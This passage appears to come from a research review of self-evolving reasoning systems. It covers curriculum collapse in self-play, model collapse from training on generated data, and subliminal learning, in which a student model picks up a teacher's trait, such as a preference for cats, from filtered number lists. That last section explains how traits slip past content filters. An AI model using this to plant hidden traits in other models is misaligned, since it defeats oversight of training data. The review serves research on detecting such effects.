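The Vendi score and epiplexity soon stopped improving, but Self-BLEU hardly changed, so a check on wording alone would have missed the problem. R-Zero already penalises similar wording within a batch. *R-Diverse* (2026) calls the problem a "diversity illusion", in which questions look different but need nearly the same reasoning, or old types of question return in later rounds. Its method stores earlier questions and compares the skills they require.

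Dineen and colleagues instead banned a different random 15% or 25% of the vocabulary for each batch the proposer wrote, so that it could not settle on one template. They exempted a few formatting symbols. The table gives the solver's average score on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | No ban | 15% banned | 25% banned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 30.1 | 38.3 | 39.3 | 36.5 |
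| Qwen3-8B | 38.9 | 39.4 | 41.1 | 43.8 |

The larger model gained 4.4 points with the stronger ban, but the smaller one got worse. To test the questions apart from the rest of the loop, the researchers took the final questions from the 8-billion-weight runs, kept those whose answers another model confirmed, and trained a new 4-billion-weight model on each run's questions. It scored 41.3 with questions from the run with the 25% ban and 38.2 with those from the run without a ban. This suggests that the questions from the run with the ban were themselves better.

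The ban did not make the proposer's answers more reliable. Their accuracy fell from 56–81% in the first round to 32–39% in the last, with or without the ban. The ban also lowered the solver's score by 1.4 points when an 8-billion-weight proposer worked with a 4-billion-weight solver.

*Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (Mishra, 2026) measured the range of topics directly by sorting about 12,500 existing mathematics problems into 128 groups by meaning. The untrained model's questions fell into 89 of these groups, but after R-Zero training they fell into only 65. One group contained 951 questions, almost all asking for the smallest n that makes one polynomial divisible by another.

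Mishra's system, Prism, keeps a running count of questions in each group and multiplies the proposer's difficulty reward by

1 + 5e^(−n/m)

where n is the count for the question's group and m is the average count. A question from an unvisited group has its reward multiplied by 6, one from an average group by about 2.8, and one from a group with three times the average count by about 1.2. The difficulty reward is zero unless between 50% and 90% of the solver's attempts agree, so a rare topic cannot make an impossible question worthwhile.

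Prism's questions covered 107 groups. The solver improved less, with its score rising from 79.6% to 81.0% on a 500-question test, or about seven more correct answers. When Mishra replaced the 5 in the formula with 1 or 8, the solver did worse than with R-Zero. The evidence that Prism broadens the questions is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it improves the solver, although Prism was rewarded for spreading its questions over the same groups used to measure its success.

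### Repeated training on generated data

A model can also lose variety without any reward, simply by training on samples of its own output. The simplest case is a bell curve. Fit a curve to 100 measurements, draw 100 new numbers from it, fit a new curve to those, and repeat. The usual estimate of the variance is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. That mean is always at least as close to the sample, by this measure, as the true mean is, so on average the estimate is 1% too low. After t rounds with n samples each, the expected variance is

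(1 − 1/n)ᵗ × the original variance

With n = 100 and t = 100, this is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37% of the original.

A few runs with unusually wide curves raise this average, but in the median run only about 13% of the variance remains. Dividing by 99 instead of 100 when estimating the variance corrects the average, but the median still falls to about 36%. The centre of the curve also drifts, typically by about 0.8 of the original standard deviation.

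Rare items disappear first. A word that makes up 1% of a text has a 37% chance of being absent from a random sample of 100 words. If it is absent and the next model copies the word frequencies in that sample, the model will never produce the word.

In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported that models decline when they train repeatedly on earlier models' outputs, an effect that became widely known as model collapse. *Language Generation with Replay* (Racca, Valko and Sanyal, 2026) summarises it as a loss of the rare parts of the original data.

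The result depends heavily on whether the old data are kept. In the bell-curve example, each new sample replaces the previous one. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) uses a simple linear model to compare replacing the data with keeping all of it, including the original data. With replacement, the error grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so after 100 rounds it is 100 times as large as after one. If the data accumulate, the newest batch makes up only 1/k of the data in round k, and its random errors add a term proportional to 1/k². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … stays below 1.65, so the error stays bounded however many rounds there are.

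Generating more data each round does not have the same effect. If round k replaces all the old data with k times as much generated data, the error term it adds is proportional to 1/k. The total error reaches about 5 times its first-round size after 100 rounds and grows without limit. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) also concludes that the remedy is to keep some real data, and argues that even 1% changes the outcome qualitatively.

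An error can be serious even when it is bounded. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) studies training on a mixture of real and generated examples, where the generated ones have systematically wrong labels. If the generated examples make up a fixed share of the data, adding more data eventually stops reducing the error. In the simplest case, the lower limit on the error is proportional to the square of that share, so reducing the share from 10% to 1% lowers the limit a hundredfold but does not remove it.

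The disagreement is partly about how to define collapse. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* defines it as error that grows without limit, while *Strong Model Collapse* includes any lasting failure to improve with more data. *Position* (2025) adds that a fixed share of real data is enough to prevent unlimited growth in error under certain conditions. It is not always necessary, because error can stay bounded when generated data accumulate, even though the share of real data falls towards zero. The theory is not settled, though. *Model non-collapse* (2025) mentions a different analysis in which loops that accumulate data without fresh real data eventually degenerate.

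### When a generator's outputs return as examples

Racca and colleagues ask whether a generator can recover from its own mistakes when it later sees them presented as real data. In their game, an opponent secretly chooses a language, meaning an infinite set of valid strings, from a known collection. Each round, the opponent shows the generator an example, and the generator produces a string. The generator succeeds if, from some point on, all its strings are valid and new.

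In the replay version, the opponent may also show any string that the generator produced earlier, even an invalid one. If the generator once produced "7" and "7" later appears as an example, that example does not establish whether 7 is valid.

Whether replay makes success impossible depends on what the generator has to guarantee. For some collections of languages, the generator can succeed after a fixed number of different examples, whichever language the opponent chose, and replay doesn't increase that number. A weaker guarantee lets the number depend on the language. Without replay, the generator can meet this guarantee for every collection that can be written as a list, but with replay it can't for some of them. If it only has to succeed after some finite time, it can do so for every such collection, even with replay.

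To protect itself, the generator could ignore examples that match its earlier outputs, much as developers clean or watermark data. But this can discard real information, because the opponent may withhold a valid string until the generator has produced it. The strongest guarantee can be achieved by restricting what the generator produces at first, so that few suspect strings can reappear among its examples. These results assume the worst possible opponent and unlimited time, so they do not show how quickly an ordinary language model would deteriorate.

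### Traits that content filters miss

Generated data can also carry a bias that no check on its content would find. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a trait from a teacher by training on teacher-generated data unrelated to that trait. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They instructed a teacher to love cats and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers, then discarded any output that contained more than numbers and separators. After training on 10,000 of the remaining lists, without seeing the instruction, a student named cats more often when asked for its favourite animal.

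Cloud and colleagues explained this by a shared starting point. Suppose the teacher and student start with the same weights, and the teacher's weights then change by a small amount Δ. Let J be the matrix that describes how the outputs on number lists respond to small changes in the weights. The two models' outputs then differ by about JΔ. A small training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights in the direction JᵀJΔ, where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. The step's component along Δ is proportional to |JΔ|², which is never negative. Learning to imitate the numbers therefore tends to move the student towards the teacher in general, including the teacher's preference for cats. If the student started from different weights, changing them by Δ would not necessarily make it more like the teacher.

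The effect can be fragile. Nief and colleagues trained their students with LoRA, a method that keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small number of added weights. A preference for cats transferred best with fewer added weights, while a preference for eagles needed more to transfer best. When they trained all the weights instead, the effect disappeared.

The prompt also mattered. One student named wolves in 50% of its answers when the test included the standard introduction used in training, but in only 13% when the test left it out. The untrained model named them in 9%.

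Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, dispute that LoRA is necessary. They produced subliminal learning in a small model, Pythia-160M, while training all its weights. They also tested whether teacher and student must share a starting point. For each pairing, the table gives the share of students who preferred the animal more strongly than every comparison student did, and the typical increase among them. By chance, this share would rarely exceed about 5%.

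| Teacher and student | Students above every comparison student | Median increase among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

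A shared starting point makes the effect much stronger but is not necessary. Transfer between different models is weak enough that other tests can miss it. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer from a larger OLMo teacher to a Qwen student for three animals. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that individual traits transfer unreliably, but that related traits form consistent clusters, and a teacher with one trait can influence the student's other traits in the same cluster.

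To find what carries the trait, Tang and colleagues also replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers that had the same overall frequencies but no other pattern. These lists kept 40% to 92% of the effect in the Pythia models and 5% to 36% in OLMo models. Much of the signal can lie in how often each number appears across the whole dataset, so no single list needs to contain anything suspicious.

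On-policy distillation also transferred preferences, even though the student wrote the text and a filter removed references to the preferred animal. The teacher's probabilities carried the preference, including those for animal names that never appeared in the text. Removing those names from the calculation greatly weakened the effect but did not eliminate it when the teacher and student came from the same model.

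Traits transferred most strongly when both networks started from the same model, as the proposer and solver usually do in self-play. None of these experiments tested self-play, but they give a reason to check the trained solver for unwanted traits as well as its data.
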